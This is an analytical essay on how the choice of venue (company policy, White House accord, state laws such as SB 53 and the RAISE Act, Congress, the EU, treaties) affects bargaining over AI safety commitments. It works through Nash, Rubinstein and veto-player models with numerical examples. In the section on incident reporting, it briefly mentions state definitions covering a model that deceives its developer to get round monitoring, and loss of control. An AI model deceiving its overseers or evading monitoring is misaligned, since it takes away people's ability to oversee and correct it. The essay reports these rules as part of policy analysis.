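# How the venue of binding decisions affects bargaining over AI safety commitments

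## Venues, parties and safety commitments

A safety commitment is an undertaking by an AI developer or a state to do, report or refrain from something to reduce the risk from AI systems. For example, a developer might commit to testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, or to delaying a release until the test results are satisfactory. Developers, governments, employees and campaigners bargain over what these commitments contain. If the bargaining succeeds, it ends in a decision by a body such as a company's board, a state legislature, the US Congress, the institutions of the European Union or a conference of treaty members. The venue is that body together with its rules for proposing, voting, vetoing and enforcing. The same parties with the same demands can reach different deals in different venues, because the venue affects who must agree and what happens if they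 don't agree.

Most of the argument concerns a handful of companies. California's law (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) defines a frontier developer as a company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting both the original run and later fine-tuning. The heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that, with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in the amended text from the New York State Senate, uses the same definitions. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a review essay on global AI governance, Chesterman (2026) observes that a few private companies decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it, while states keep their powers over markets, infrastructure and the firms themselves, so each side has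 something to bargain with.

### What makes a venue

Five features describe a venue:

- Who may propose. Any member of Congress can introduce a bill. In the European Union, with few exceptions, only the European Commission can propose legislation.
- Who must consent. A US federal statute needs majorities in the House and the Senate and the president's signature, or two thirds of both chambers to override a veto. Anyone whose consent a change requires is a veto player.
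- What happens without agreement. If Congress passes nothing, state AI laws stay in force. If a company's executives cannot agree on a new safety policy, the old one stands. Bargaining theorists call this outcome the disagreement point; the plainer word is fallback.
- Whom the decision binds. New York's act reaches frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state. A pledge reaches only those who sign it.
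- Who enforces. This may be an attorney general, a regulator, a court, a business partner, or nobody except the party that made the promise.

A single level of government can contain several venues with different rules. Congress and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection and competition agency, are both federal, but a statute has to pass the hurdles just listed, while the FTC needed a 2–0 vote to seek comment on a proposed policy statement about when federal law displaces state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A policy statement is easier to issue than a statute but has less legal force. States also have more than one venue. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which gives broad rulemaking and enforcement authority to the New York Department of Financial Services, as Davis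 Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. A developer that disliked the statute can now argue with the department over the rules.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six arrangements for governing AI and records the level at which each operates separately from its design. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and Britain's AI Security Institute are both national bodies, but the FDA can withdraw permission to market a medical device, while the institute evaluates frontier models before release and cannot grant or revoke licences.

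Some gatherings, such as summits, look like venues for binding decisions but are only forums for discussion. A summit usually ends with a declaration, but the declaration obliges nobody to act and no one can enforce it. The 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park did prompt governments on several continents to set up safety institutes. But Chesterman notes that by 2025 Britain and the United States had renamed theirs, and that many who attended that year's summit thought it was more like a trade show than a forum on managing AI. Summit discussions can help prepare a binding decision, but another body must make it.

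### Degrees of binding

A commitment is binding to the extent that someone other than the promisor can enforce it, leaving the promisor worse off for breaking it.

The lowest level is a policy that a company writes for itself and can rewrite, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) describes that policy's main parts as capability thresholds, risk reports, executive approvals and, for some decisions, outside review. The company sets the thresholds, and its executives decide whether a model has crossed one.

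Companies that make a public safety pledge may face legal action if they break it. On September 29, 2026, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) lists the accord's four layers of control: controls that monitor models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The law firm points out that a signatory that breaks its word may face claims of deceptive practice, or action by the Securities and Exchange Commission if a public company's departure from the pledge misleads investors. These legal risks come from misleading people, not from running an unsafe model. A breach can also be hard to prove if the pledge only commits companies to try. CNA's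 *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that when officials and companies met on December 3 to set dates, the White House announced that the companies "will aim to" have a board committee meet by the end of January 2027.

A contract gives a named counterparty the power to enforce it. Arnold & Porter expect that customers may write the accord's controls into supply agreements and procurement terms. Suppose a government department buys access to a model on condition that an outside auditor checks the developer's controls every year. If the developer drops the audit, the department can cancel or sue without a new law. A member of the public worried about the same model ordinarily can do neither.

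The state enforces statutes. Under the RAISE Act, New York's attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow the company's own safety framework. The act gives private citizens no right to sue. Even for a company with revenue of $500 million, which only just counts as large, the maximum fine is only 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a first violation and 0.6 per cent for a later one. The percentages are far smaller for the biggest developers. A separate clause, which may matter more, forbids a large frontier developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file.

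A treaty binds governments, which must then pass laws to bind companies. The Montreal Protocol, under which states phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the standard example of a successful treaty, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the standard example of inspection under treaty. A treaty belongs at the top of the scale in that no government can rewrite it alone. However, governments can withdraw from treaties, and a treaty without inspectors may constrain a company less than a state fine would. Chesterman finds that international responses to AI have so far been "overwhelmingly non-binding".

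The steps can also combine, as in California, where large frontier developers write their own safety commitments and the state enforces them. Developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. They may change it if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. But while a framework is in effect, breaking it can cost a developer up to $1 million per violation, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature.

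### The parties

Frontier developers want rules they can plan around, which in the United States mostly means one set of rules. Their trade associations argue for this publicly. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Its president, Matt Schruers, says the real question is whether the country has "a harmonized national approach". Developers also fear that if they delay a model for safety reasons, they may lose customers to rivals that do not. Chesterman writes that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory but oppose any specific proposal in practice.

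Smaller developers worry instead that the largest firms and the government will settle the rules between themselves. In August 2026 the administration agreed with the leading companies on a voluntary scheme for reviewing frontier models, and declined to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the scheme appears to leave out open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. This spares their developers a review, but it may also push customers towards closed models that seem to have government approval. Some open-source developers think that would be worse than being reviewed.

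Employees often learn of a danger before anyone outside the company does, and they want to be able to report it without losing their jobs. California's law bars developers from using contracts or policies to stop covered employees from reporting such dangers to the authorities. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* adds that whistleblowers can sue in their own name and recover legal fees if a company violates their rights.

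State lawmakers want to regulate AI while Congress has not, and they fear losing the power to do so. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House, has proposed that developers publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, but he objects to a proposed three-year bar on state rules. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he told a panel (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. A federal ceiling preempts stricter state laws, whereas a federal floor lets them stand.

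Members of Congress want different things from the bargain. Some want a national framework of audits and reports, some want to stop the most advanced development altogether, and committee leaders want their own committees to handle the subject. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They will still need a Republican president's signature for most of what they pass. Doing nothing is also risky for them, since 56 per cent of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote.

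The White House wants what its March 2026 legislative framework calls a "minimally burdensome national standard", and prefers voluntary arrangements to comprehensive regulation. It fears that rules will slow American companies down. In October President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" that is to consult groups including consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

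The European Commission administers the EU's AI Act, which has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Among other things, they must document their models and pass information to the businesses that build on them. The Commission wants those duties to work for companies based mostly outside Europe, and it faces the usual regulatory dilemma. As Chesterman describes it, acting too fast drives innovation to more permissive places, while acting too slowly leaves citizens bearing the risk. Most other governments have less to bargain with and fear living under arrangements that others made. The United Nations estimated in 2024 that only seven states, the members of the G7, belonged to all seven of the leading international AI initiatives, and that about a hundred belonged to none.

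Safety groups want public, enforceable rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy nonprofit in Washington, said of the unpublished review scheme, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Privacy and civil-rights groups are often allies on this issue. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that Congress should match the strongest state protections.

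### What they bargain over

The usual demands differ in how much control a developer gives up. A developer gives up the least by publishing a safety plan. California requires these plans to cover ten subjects, such as the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of using a model inside the company, but lets the developer decide what level of danger is too high.

Testing lets outsiders examine a developer's model. Under the federal review scheme, a developer may hand over a closed model for up to 30 days before release if the model is state of the art and poses a national-security risk. A source told Nolan that the government had not clearly defined either condition. Outside audits go further because the auditor examines the company's controls as well as its product. California asks only that large developers disclose how involved third-party evaluators were in their risk assessments.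 The signatories of the White House accord have agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026.

California and New York both require developers to report "critical safety incidents", which they define narrowly. Examples include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring in a way that markedly raises catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion of damage. California gives developers 15 days from discovery to report an incident, while New York gives them 72 hours from when they reasonably believe one has occurred. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

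The most contested demands would let a government overrule the developer. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would allow the secretary of commerce to suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that Senate negotiators have worked on, which would create a similar power and also override state AI laws. A pause in training would go further, because it would stop work on models that do not yet exist. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would halt advanced AI development until a federal safety agency is in place.

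### The main venues in December 2026

| Venue | Who may propose | Who must consent | Without agreement | Whom it binds | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Management | Executives, sometimes the board | Current policy stands | The company | The company; for published frameworks, also the attorney general in California and, from January 2027, New York |
| White House accord | Administration and companies | Each signatory | No pledge | Six companies | No direct enforcer; deception or securities claims possible |
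| California legislature | Legislators | Both houses and the governor, or two thirds of both houses | SB 53 stands | Frontier developers | Attorney general |
| New York legislature | Legislators | Both houses and the governor, or two thirds of both houses | RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 | Frontier developers active in the state | Attorney general; Department of Financial Services |
| New York Department of Financial Services | The department | Its superintendent | The act applies without further rules | Developers under the act | The department |
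| US Congress | Any member | House, Senate and president, or two thirds of both chambers | State laws stand | Developers nationwide; states, where it preempts | The agency that the statute names |
| Federal Trade Commission | The commission | A majority of commissioners | Existing law stands | Companies in its jurisdiction | The commission, through orders and courts |
| European Union | European Commission | Parliament and Council | AI Act stands | Providers and users of AI in the EU market | Commission for general-purpose models; national authorities for most other systems |
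| Treaty conference | Member states | Each state that joins | National laws only | States that ratify | Other members; inspectors, if the treaty creates them |

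## How the outcome without a deal sets each side's leverage

A venue's fallback, meaning the outcome if the parties reach no deal, also affects the terms of any deal they do reach. The better a developer would do under the fallback, the weaker the rule it can hold out for. Bargaining theory makes this idea precise enough to calculate with.

### The Nash bargaining solution

Economists used to attribute the division of a bargain to a vague "bargaining ability", as Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, recount. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a way to predict the deal that two rational and equally skilled bargainers will reach. He started from payoffs, which are numbers that record how much each party values each outcome and how it feels about risk. He then set four conditions:

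- The parties do not settle on one deal if another would suit both of them better.
- If their positions are identical, they get equal payoffs.
- Measuring a party's payoff on a different scale does not change the deal.
- Taking away deals that the parties would have passed over anyway does not change the deal either.

Only one rule meets all four conditions. Under that rule, the predicted deal is the one with the largest product of the two parties' gains, where a party's gain is how much better off it would be than under the fallback. Multiplying favours balanced gains, since 5 and 5 give 25, while 8 and 2 give only 16.

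Let uD and uL be the payoffs to developers and lawmakers from a deal, and let dD and dL be their payoffs without one. The Nash bargaining solution is the deal that maximises (uD − dD)(uL − dL) among those that leave neither side worse off than having no deal.

Suppose developers and safety-minded lawmakers are bargaining over one rule whose stringency, s, runs from 0 to 10. Developers get 10 − s and lawmakers get s. The product is then (10 − s − dD)(s − dL), which is largest when the two gains are equal. Solving for s gives

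s* = (10 − dD + dL)/2.

Now suppose that there will be no rule anywhere if the talks fail. Developers would get 9 instead of 10 because the public would distrust their products, and lawmakers would get 0. With this fallback of (9, 0), s* = (10 − 9 + 0)/2 = 0.5. Lawmakers get almost nothing because all they can offer developers is relief from a little public distrust.

Suppose instead that state laws stay in force at a stringency of 6 if the talks fail. The laws differ from state to state, and complying with all of them lowers developers' payoff by a further 3. Developers would get 10 − 6 − 3 = 1 and lawmakers would get 6, so the fallback is (1, 6) and s* = (10 − 1 + 6)/2 = 7.5. With the same people and the same chamber, the change in fallback alone raises the agreed stringency from 0.5 to 7.5.

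Developers would accept a national rule stricter than the state laws they dislike because a single rule spares them the loss of 3 caused by differences between those laws. Lawmakers can demand half of that benefit, which they take as 1.5 extra points of stringency. Developers still end up with 2.5 rather than 1.

The formula also gives the effect of smaller changes. If every state law became one point stricter, s* would rise by one point, because the fallback would get worse for developers and better for lawmakers. If the differences between the laws became one point more burdensome for developers, s* would rise by only half a point. This is awkward for trade associations that complain about the burden of conflicting state laws. They may persuade undecided legislators that the country needs a single rule, but they also show the other side how much developers would concede to get one.

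### Fallbacks and outside options

An outside option is something that one party can get by leaving the talks. It differs from the fallback, which both parties live with while they have no agreement. Muthoo (2009), in *Outside Options*, gives the example of an academic economist who is negotiating pay with one university and has a fixed offer from another, which the economist can take only by leaving the negotiation.

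In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model of bargaining, two parties take turns proposing how to split a sum. The other party either accepts the offer or refuses it and makes a counteroffer in the next period. They can go on forever, but waiting makes any deal worth less. Suppose they have 10 to split, both get nothing until they agree, and a payoff one period away is worth 90 per cent of the same payoff now.

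The proposer should offer the other party just enough that waiting would gain them nothing. If the proposer's share is x, a party that refuses becomes the proposer next period and can then keep x, which is worth 0.9x today. The current proposer must therefore offer 0.9x, so 10 − x = 0.9x, and x is about 5.26. The other party gets about 4.74 and accepts at once. As the time between offers shrinks, the advantage of going first disappears and each side gets 5. That is also the Nash solution when the fallback is (0, 0), so Rubinstein's model gives a reason to expect Nash's result when people trade offers.

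If one party has an outside option worth 3, the other can ignore its threat to leave, because leaving would mean giving up 5 to get 3. The split remains 5 and 5. If the option is worth 6, the threat is credible, and the other party has to offer 6 to prevent an exit. It has no reason to offer more, so the split is 6 and 4. Under what economists call the outside-option principle, an option changes the deal only if it is worth more than its owner would get by staying, and then the owner gets exactly what the option is worth.

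Treating the outside option as a fallback would give the wrong answer. With dD = 0, Nash's formula gives 6.5 when dL = 3 and 8 when dL = 6. In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) compared the two methods and found that the outside-option principle predicted the results well compared with the conventional method of treating outside options as fallbacks in the formula.

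In AI policy, then, laws already in force give lawmakers more leverage than laws they could still pass. In the earlier example, state laws in force at a stringency of 6 led to a national rule of 7.5. Suppose instead that no state has legislated yet, but the lawmakers could leave the national talks and get the states to pass the same laws. The fallback during the talks is still (9, 0), which alone would produce a rule of 0.5. Leaving is worth 6 to the lawmakers, so developers must offer 6 to keep them in the talks, but not 7.5. If getting the state laws passed would take time and effort that the lawmakers value at 2, leaving is worth only 4, and developers need to offer only 4.

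Binmore and colleagues distinguish three ways talks can fail: an impasse, in which they drag on forever; a breakdown, in which an outside event ends them; and an exit, in which a party chooses to leave. The right fallback depends on which of these the parties fear. If the main harm from disagreement is delay, the fallback is what each party receives during the impasse. In a strike, for example, it is what the firm and the workers live on while the strike lasts. If the main danger is a breakdown, such as an election that removes the bill's sponsors, the fallback is whatever follows the breakdown. Exit matters only if a party would do better by leaving, and if both would, there is no deal.

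The outside-option principle assumes that a party has to hear the other side's offer before it leaves, which gives the other side a last chance to match the outside option. If a party can make an offer, see it refused and leave at once, as in a quick telephone deal, the result is no longer certain. The other side then believes a threat to leave in only some of the possible equilibria.

A similar problem arises in a model where a seller has two possible buyers, one who values the goods at 10 and another who values them at 6. The outside-option principle predicts a price of 6, which comes from an equilibrium in which past offers do not affect what the parties do. *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle* shows that if their behavior can depend on past offers, any price from 5 to 10 can be an equilibrium when the parties are very patient.

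### Who loses by delay

So far we have assumed that both sides are equally patient. If one is less patient, it gets a smaller share of the surplus, which is the amount by which a deal improves on the fallback. When offers follow each other quickly, the lawmakers' share is rD/(rD + rL), where rD and rL are the rates at which developers and lawmakers discount the future.

If a month's delay reduces the value of a deal by 2 per cent for developers and 4 per cent for lawmakers, lawmakers get a third of the surplus instead of half. When the fallback is no rule, the surplus is 1 and the agreed stringency falls from 0.5 to about 0.33. When the fallback is state laws, the surplus is 3 and the stringency falls from 7.5 to 7. Patience matters much less than the fallback in these examples, because however patient either side is, the rule cannot fall below 6 when the fallback is state laws or rise above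 1 when it is no rule.

Patience can matter much more if delay costs each side a fixed amount per period, as legal fees might, instead of a percentage of the deal. In that version of Rubinstein's model, the side with the lower cost takes the whole surplus if it makes the first offer. If the side with the higher cost goes first, it keeps only an amount equal to its rival's cost for one period. A tiny difference in costs can therefore decide who gets nearly all of the surplus, which is a reason to doubt that this version describes many real negotiations.

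Which side loses from delay in AI policy talks depends on what rules apply in the meantime. If there are none, developers can keep training and selling models. Delay then hurts safety-minded lawmakers, because each month brings more capable models that their rule will cover late or not at all. Open-weight models are an extreme case, since a later law cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. The faster capabilities advance, the more these lawmakers lose with each month of delay.

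If state laws apply until there is a deal, lawmakers can wait more easily, while developers must keep spending money to comply with laws that differ from state to state. This may be hardest on small developers, which have fewer lawyers and less cash. Fast AI progress can still weaken the lawmakers' position if the state laws were written for older systems and cover new dangers badly.

Delay can also change the fallback. Developers who expect a serious accident in the next year have a reason to settle now, before public anger makes stricter laws likely. Lawmakers who expect the industry to grow richer and more influential also have a reason to settle now. Rubinstein's basic model omits this effect because it assumes that the parties face the same bargain every period, except that its value shrinks. When capabilities are changing quickly, beliefs about next year's fallback may matter more than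 ordinary impatience.

### Acting alone

An outside option can matter even more in a venue where several parties have a veto. *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action* (Voeten 2001) models bargaining between states with conflicting interests, any of which can block a decision. One of them, a superpower, can also act without the others' approval, alone or with an ally. Voeten finds that this ability lets the superpower win agreements that another state would otherwise veto, though they are usually not its ideal agreements.

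An example shows why, though it leaves out most of Voeten's game. Suppose a council is deciding how strongly to intervene in a conflict, on a scale from 0 to 10, and the current level is 2. The superpower wants 10, while a rival with a veto wants 0. If the council is the only way to act, the rival blocks every increase and the level stays at 2. Now suppose the superpower can raise the level to 8 by acting alone, but doing so has drawbacks that it counts as 3 points. Acting alone is then worth 8 − 3 = 5 to the superpower, so it will accept any agreement above 5. The rival prefers any agreement below 8 to the superpower acting alone. They can settle on 6, for instance, which is far above the current level but still well below the 10 the superpower wants.

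This deal can fail if the rival doubts that the superpower would really act. Suppose the rival puts the chance at 40 per cent. It then expects a veto to lead to an average level of 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4, which is better for it than any agreement the superpower would accept, so it vetoes the proposal. If the superpower was serious, it now acts alone, which leaves both of them worse off than an agreement at 6. Voeten finds that uncertainty can lead in this way to unilateral action that everyone would have preferred to avoid, and uses the model to help explain the Security Council's failure to agree on intervention in Kosovo.

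Doubt can also help the superpower. If the rival thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the superpower would act alone, it expects a level of 7.4 after a veto and prefers to accept 6. It may accept even if the superpower is bluffing, in which case the council authorises an action that the superpower would not have started without the council's approval.

A large US state that could pass its own AI law has a similar option while its representatives bargain over a federal bill. So does a government that hosts leading developers and could regulate them without waiting for a treaty. Both need others' consent for a federal law or treaty, and each gains leverage only if the others believe it would act alone.

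Powell (1996), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of Power*, studies bargaining in which a party can try to impose its preferred settlement but may fail. The examples include going to court, going to war, and asking voters to pass a law by popular initiative, which interest groups could do in 23 US states at the time. The parties alternate offers as in Rubinstein's model, but either can stop bargaining and try to impose a settlement. One side then wins everything, and both incur a cost. Each side knows its own cost but not the other's.

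Powell calls a party "dissatisfied" if it expects more from forcing the issue than from ordinary bargaining. At most one party can be dissatisfied, because forcing the issue leaves the two with less in total. The satisfied party in effect makes a final offer. The dissatisfied party would gain nothing from a counteroffer, so it either accepts or forces the issue.

Suppose safety groups and developers have 10 to divide, and ordinary bargaining would give each side 5. The safety groups could instead put a strict AI law to the voters, who would give them either all 10 or nothing. The campaign would cost developers 1. It would cost the groups between 1 and 5, and the developers think every amount in that range is equally likely. If the groups have a 60 per cent chance of winning, a campaign is worth 6 to them minus its cost, which is at most 5. The developers therefore offer 5, and the groups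 don't campaign.

If the chance of winning is 80 per cent, a campaign is worth between 3 and 7 to the groups. The developers could guarantee a deal by offering 7, but they would keep only 3. If they offer 6, the groups accept three times in four, and the developers keep 4. Otherwise there is a campaign, from which the developers expect 10 − 8 − 1 = 1. Offering 6 gives them 3.25 on average, which is better than a certain 3, so they accept a one-in-four risk of a campaign. Stronger safety groups get better offers, but talks with them are also more likely to fail.

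Powell's general result fits this pattern. If the parties are risk-neutral, the chance of a breakdown never falls as the gap widens between what force would bring and what ordinary bargaining would bring. The risk depends on how far the current bargain is from the expected result of a fight, so neither equal power nor one side's dominance guarantees a peaceful settlement. A safety group that has just become popular with voters but still gets only small concessions from legislators is likely to try a ballot campaign.

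### Hidden weakness and shallow agreements

In Voeten's and Powell's work, the parties worry about what others could do if the talks failed today. Parties to a long-term agreement must also consider how the agreement will change their options later. If a country dismantles something it would need to act alone, its partner can then demand better terms.

Urpelainen (2012), in *How uncertainty about outside options impedes international cooperation*, models this problem for two states that can choose shallow cooperation, which is easy to reverse, or deep cooperation, which is worth more but makes each state dependent on the other. They then bargain over the benefits, and each gets what it would have without a deal plus half the surplus, as in Nash's solution. Some states are vulnerable, meaning they would be left badly off if deep cooperation later collapsed. Only the state itself knows whether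 it is vulnerable.

Suppose shallow cooperation is worth 5 to each of two states, and deep cooperation is worth 20 in total. If deep cooperation collapsed, the more vulnerable state would get −40 and its partner −10. The surplus from keeping it going is therefore 20 + 40 + 10 = 70, and each state gets half. The vulnerable state gets −40 + 35 = −5, while its partner gets −10 + 35 = 25. The vulnerable state would do better to refuse deep cooperation. If both sides knew this, the partner could pay it 12 in advance, which would leave the vulnerable state with 7 and the partner with 13, both more than they would get from shallow cooperation.

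Any state can claim to be vulnerable. The claim lets it avoid compensating a partner that really is vulnerable, and may bring it a payment from a partner that is not. Because states can gain from false claims, nobody can rely on claims of vulnerability, and unequal partners settle for shallow cooperation even when a deep agreement would be worth much more. Urpelainen points to the failed 1983–1985 talks on a joint European fighter aircraft, where French negotiators worried that West German firms would learn enough from the project to build fighters alone and compete with France for exports.

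Suppose two countries are considering a joint pause in training advanced AI models. One could restart within weeks because it kept its engineers and chips together, while the other would need a year. Once the pause began, the faster country could threaten to restart unless it got better terms. The slower country would want compensation for that risk, but the faster one could claim that it would also be slow to restart. They might agree to exchange safety tests instead of pausing training.

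Urpelainen considers two remedies. A vulnerable state could prove its weakness by doing something that a stronger state would lose too much by copying. Such actions are hard to find because stronger states are usually better at adjusting. The states could also hand the work to an international organisation, so that neither can threaten to stop doing it. That helps only if the organisation can carry out the policy itself, and powerful members may still influence it informally. Better communication alone can make deep agreements rarer. Where vulnerable states would otherwise have risked a deep agreement, a forum in which every state declares its position reveals which pairs are unequal, and those pairs then choose a shallow agreement.

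Agreements may also start shallow because members know they might want to leave. *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* (2018) models countries that are unsure what policies they will need at home in the future. In this model, the possibility of exit lowers the best initial level of cooperation. That level is always below full cooperation but high enough that a country might later want to leave.

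### Where the simple model fails

The worked examples put every safety rule on a single scale, so whatever lawmakers gain, developers lose. But real bills contain several demands, and the parties care about them to different degrees. Suppose developers would lose 1 from an outside audit and lawmakers would gain 3, while developers would lose 4 from a government power to suspend models and lawmakers would gain 2. If they met halfway on both, developers would lose 2.5 and lawmakers would gain 2.5. With a full audit and no suspension power, developers would lose only 1 and lawmakers would gain 3, so both sides would prefer that deal. They can make this trade only in a venue with authority over both demands.

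Some demands are also hard to divide. A law either creates a power to suspend models or does not, although the conditions for using it can vary. Limits on how finely a deal can be divided can prevent Rubinstein's model from giving a single answer. Binmore and colleagues show that if the two parties can only split a dollar into whole cents, and are patient enough, every division becomes a possible equilibrium. Every division is also possible when three parties must all agree and each values a payoff in the next period at half its present value or more. Most AI bills involve more than three parties, so the two-party formula is better for predicting which way a change of fallback shifts a deal than for predicting the exact terms.

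The payoffs are open to dispute too. Developers may want some regulation, because it can reassure customers and bind less careful rivals. If their ideal stringency were 3, both they and the lawmakers would prefer 3 to anything weaker and would argue only about how much further to go. Developers' attitude to risk also affects the outcome. If failure gives both sides nothing, the Nash solution rises from 5 to about 6.7 when developers dislike risk so much that their payoff is the square root of 10 − s. They concede more because they are more afraid of ending with nothing. Nobody can observe these payoffs directly, and each side has reasons to misdescribe its own.

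The fallback is also not always fixed before the talks begin. Nash later extended his theory to let each party choose what it would do if there were no agreement, so each picks a threat that improves its own fallback or worsens the other's. This works only if the threats are binding. A developer's warning that it will stop selling its models in a state gives it little leverage if everyone expects it to change its mind when customers complain. Changing the law is a more reliable way to change the fallback. Lawmakers can pass state rules before federal talks start, and developers can try to get those rules suspended.

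The parties may also disagree about the fallback. Suppose state laws at a stringency of 6 are in force, but a court might strike them all down. If both sides put the chance at one half, the expected fallback is halfway between (9, 0) and (1, 6), which is (5, 3), and they agree on a rule of 4. Now suppose developers are sure the court will strike the laws down, while lawmakers are sure it will not. Developers expect 9 without a deal and refuse any rule above 1, while lawmakers expect 6 and refuse any rule below 6, so the talks fail. If the laws survive, developers get 1 and lawmakers get 6, when a deal could have given them 2.5 and 7.5.

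A smaller disagreement can also prevent a deal. If the lawmakers remain certain that the laws will survive, developers will accept a rule of 6 only if they see at most a 37.5 per cent chance that the laws will not survive. Above that figure, no rule satisfies both sides, even though a deal would save developers the cost of complying with different state laws.

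## How vetoes and ratification change what can be agreed

In most of the examples so far, two sides could settle on any deal that both preferred to the fallback. Legislators and treaty negotiators usually also need the consent of others, who often have to vote yes or no on a text they cannot change. Their vote depends on how the text compares with the law already in force.

### The agenda-setter model

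The standard model of a yes-or-no vote comes from work on local budgets. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) describes officials, such as a school superintendent, who propose a budget to voters and want it to be as large as possible. Voters cannot propose a different budget, and if they reject this one, spending reverts to a level fixed by law. The officials can therefore get the largest budget that a majority prefers to the fixed level, which may be well above what the median voter wants. Romer and Rosenthal call whoever controls the proposal the agenda setter.

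Suppose House leaders propose an AI safety bill that the Senate can only pass or reject. On a scale of stringency, the leaders want 8, the Senate wants 3, and current law is at 1. Everyone prefers rules closer to their own ideal, and anyone who is indifferent votes yes. A rule of 5 is as far above 3 as current law is below it, so 5 is the most the Senate will accept, and the leaders propose it. If the Senate could amend the bill, it would change the 5 to a 3, which the leaders would still prefer to current law. Barring amendments therefore gains the leaders 2 points of stringency.

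Now suppose the president must also consent, and he wants 2. He will accept nothing above 3, so his veto power lowers the bill from 5 to 3.

If current law is at 6, the Senate blocks any increase because it wants 3, and the House leaders block any cut because they want 8. The law stays at 6 even though that is nobody's ideal.

In general, a veto player who wants v and faces a weaker existing law q will accept anything up to 2v − q. The table gives this limit for several values of q.

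| Current law | New law if House leaders and Senate must agree | New law if the president must agree too |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 |

Extra vetoes make the status quo harder to change. They help developers where there is no AI law, because each additional person who must consent can weaken or block a bill. They can also help safety advocates once a strict law is in place, because repeal needs consent too, but only while at least one person with a veto prefers that law to the weaker rule on offer.

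The table also shows that a weaker current law can lead to a stricter new one. When House leaders need only the Senate's approval, they get 6 if there is no current law but 4 if the current law is at 2. Romer and Rosenthal found the same pattern in budgets, where the agenda setter can demand more when the fallback is worse. Voters can even be better off if officials may levy some tax without their approval, because officials can then no longer threaten them with a budget of zero.

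Before 1987, an Oregon school district whose voters rejected its levy often fell back to very low spending or none. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed at least the previous year's spending in dollars. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that the safety net sharply limited districts' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

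If AI legislation works the same way, developers who expect a strict bill have a reason to support a weak one first. A law at 2 would make undecided senators harder to win over to a strict bill later, because they would compare it with the weak law instead of with no law. That advantage may not last if more capable systems make the weak law less protective, since senators may come to see it as little better than no law.

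Romer and Rosenthal's model assumes a single vote and an agenda setter who knows exactly what every voter wants. Rosenthal acknowledges in *The Setter Model* that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on the political process. In practice, House leaders can misjudge what the Senate will accept, propose 6 and get nothing.

### Counting veto players

Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, compares systems of government by their veto players. A constitution gives some players their veto, such as the US president and the two chambers of Congress. Others are parties whose support a coalition government needs to survive. A British government with a single-party majority has only one veto player, so it could pass or repeal an AI law more easily than the United States could.

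Tsebelis argues that policy is harder to change when there are more veto players, when their positions are further apart, and when each is more united internally. An additional veto player does not always make change harder. In the example above, adding a regulator who wants 5 and must also consent would change nothing, because the regulator would accept everything that the Senate and the president accept, whereas adding someone who wants 1 would block any increase from 1. Internal unity matters mainly when a bill covers several issues, because a proposer can then assemble a majority in more ways if the chamber is divided.

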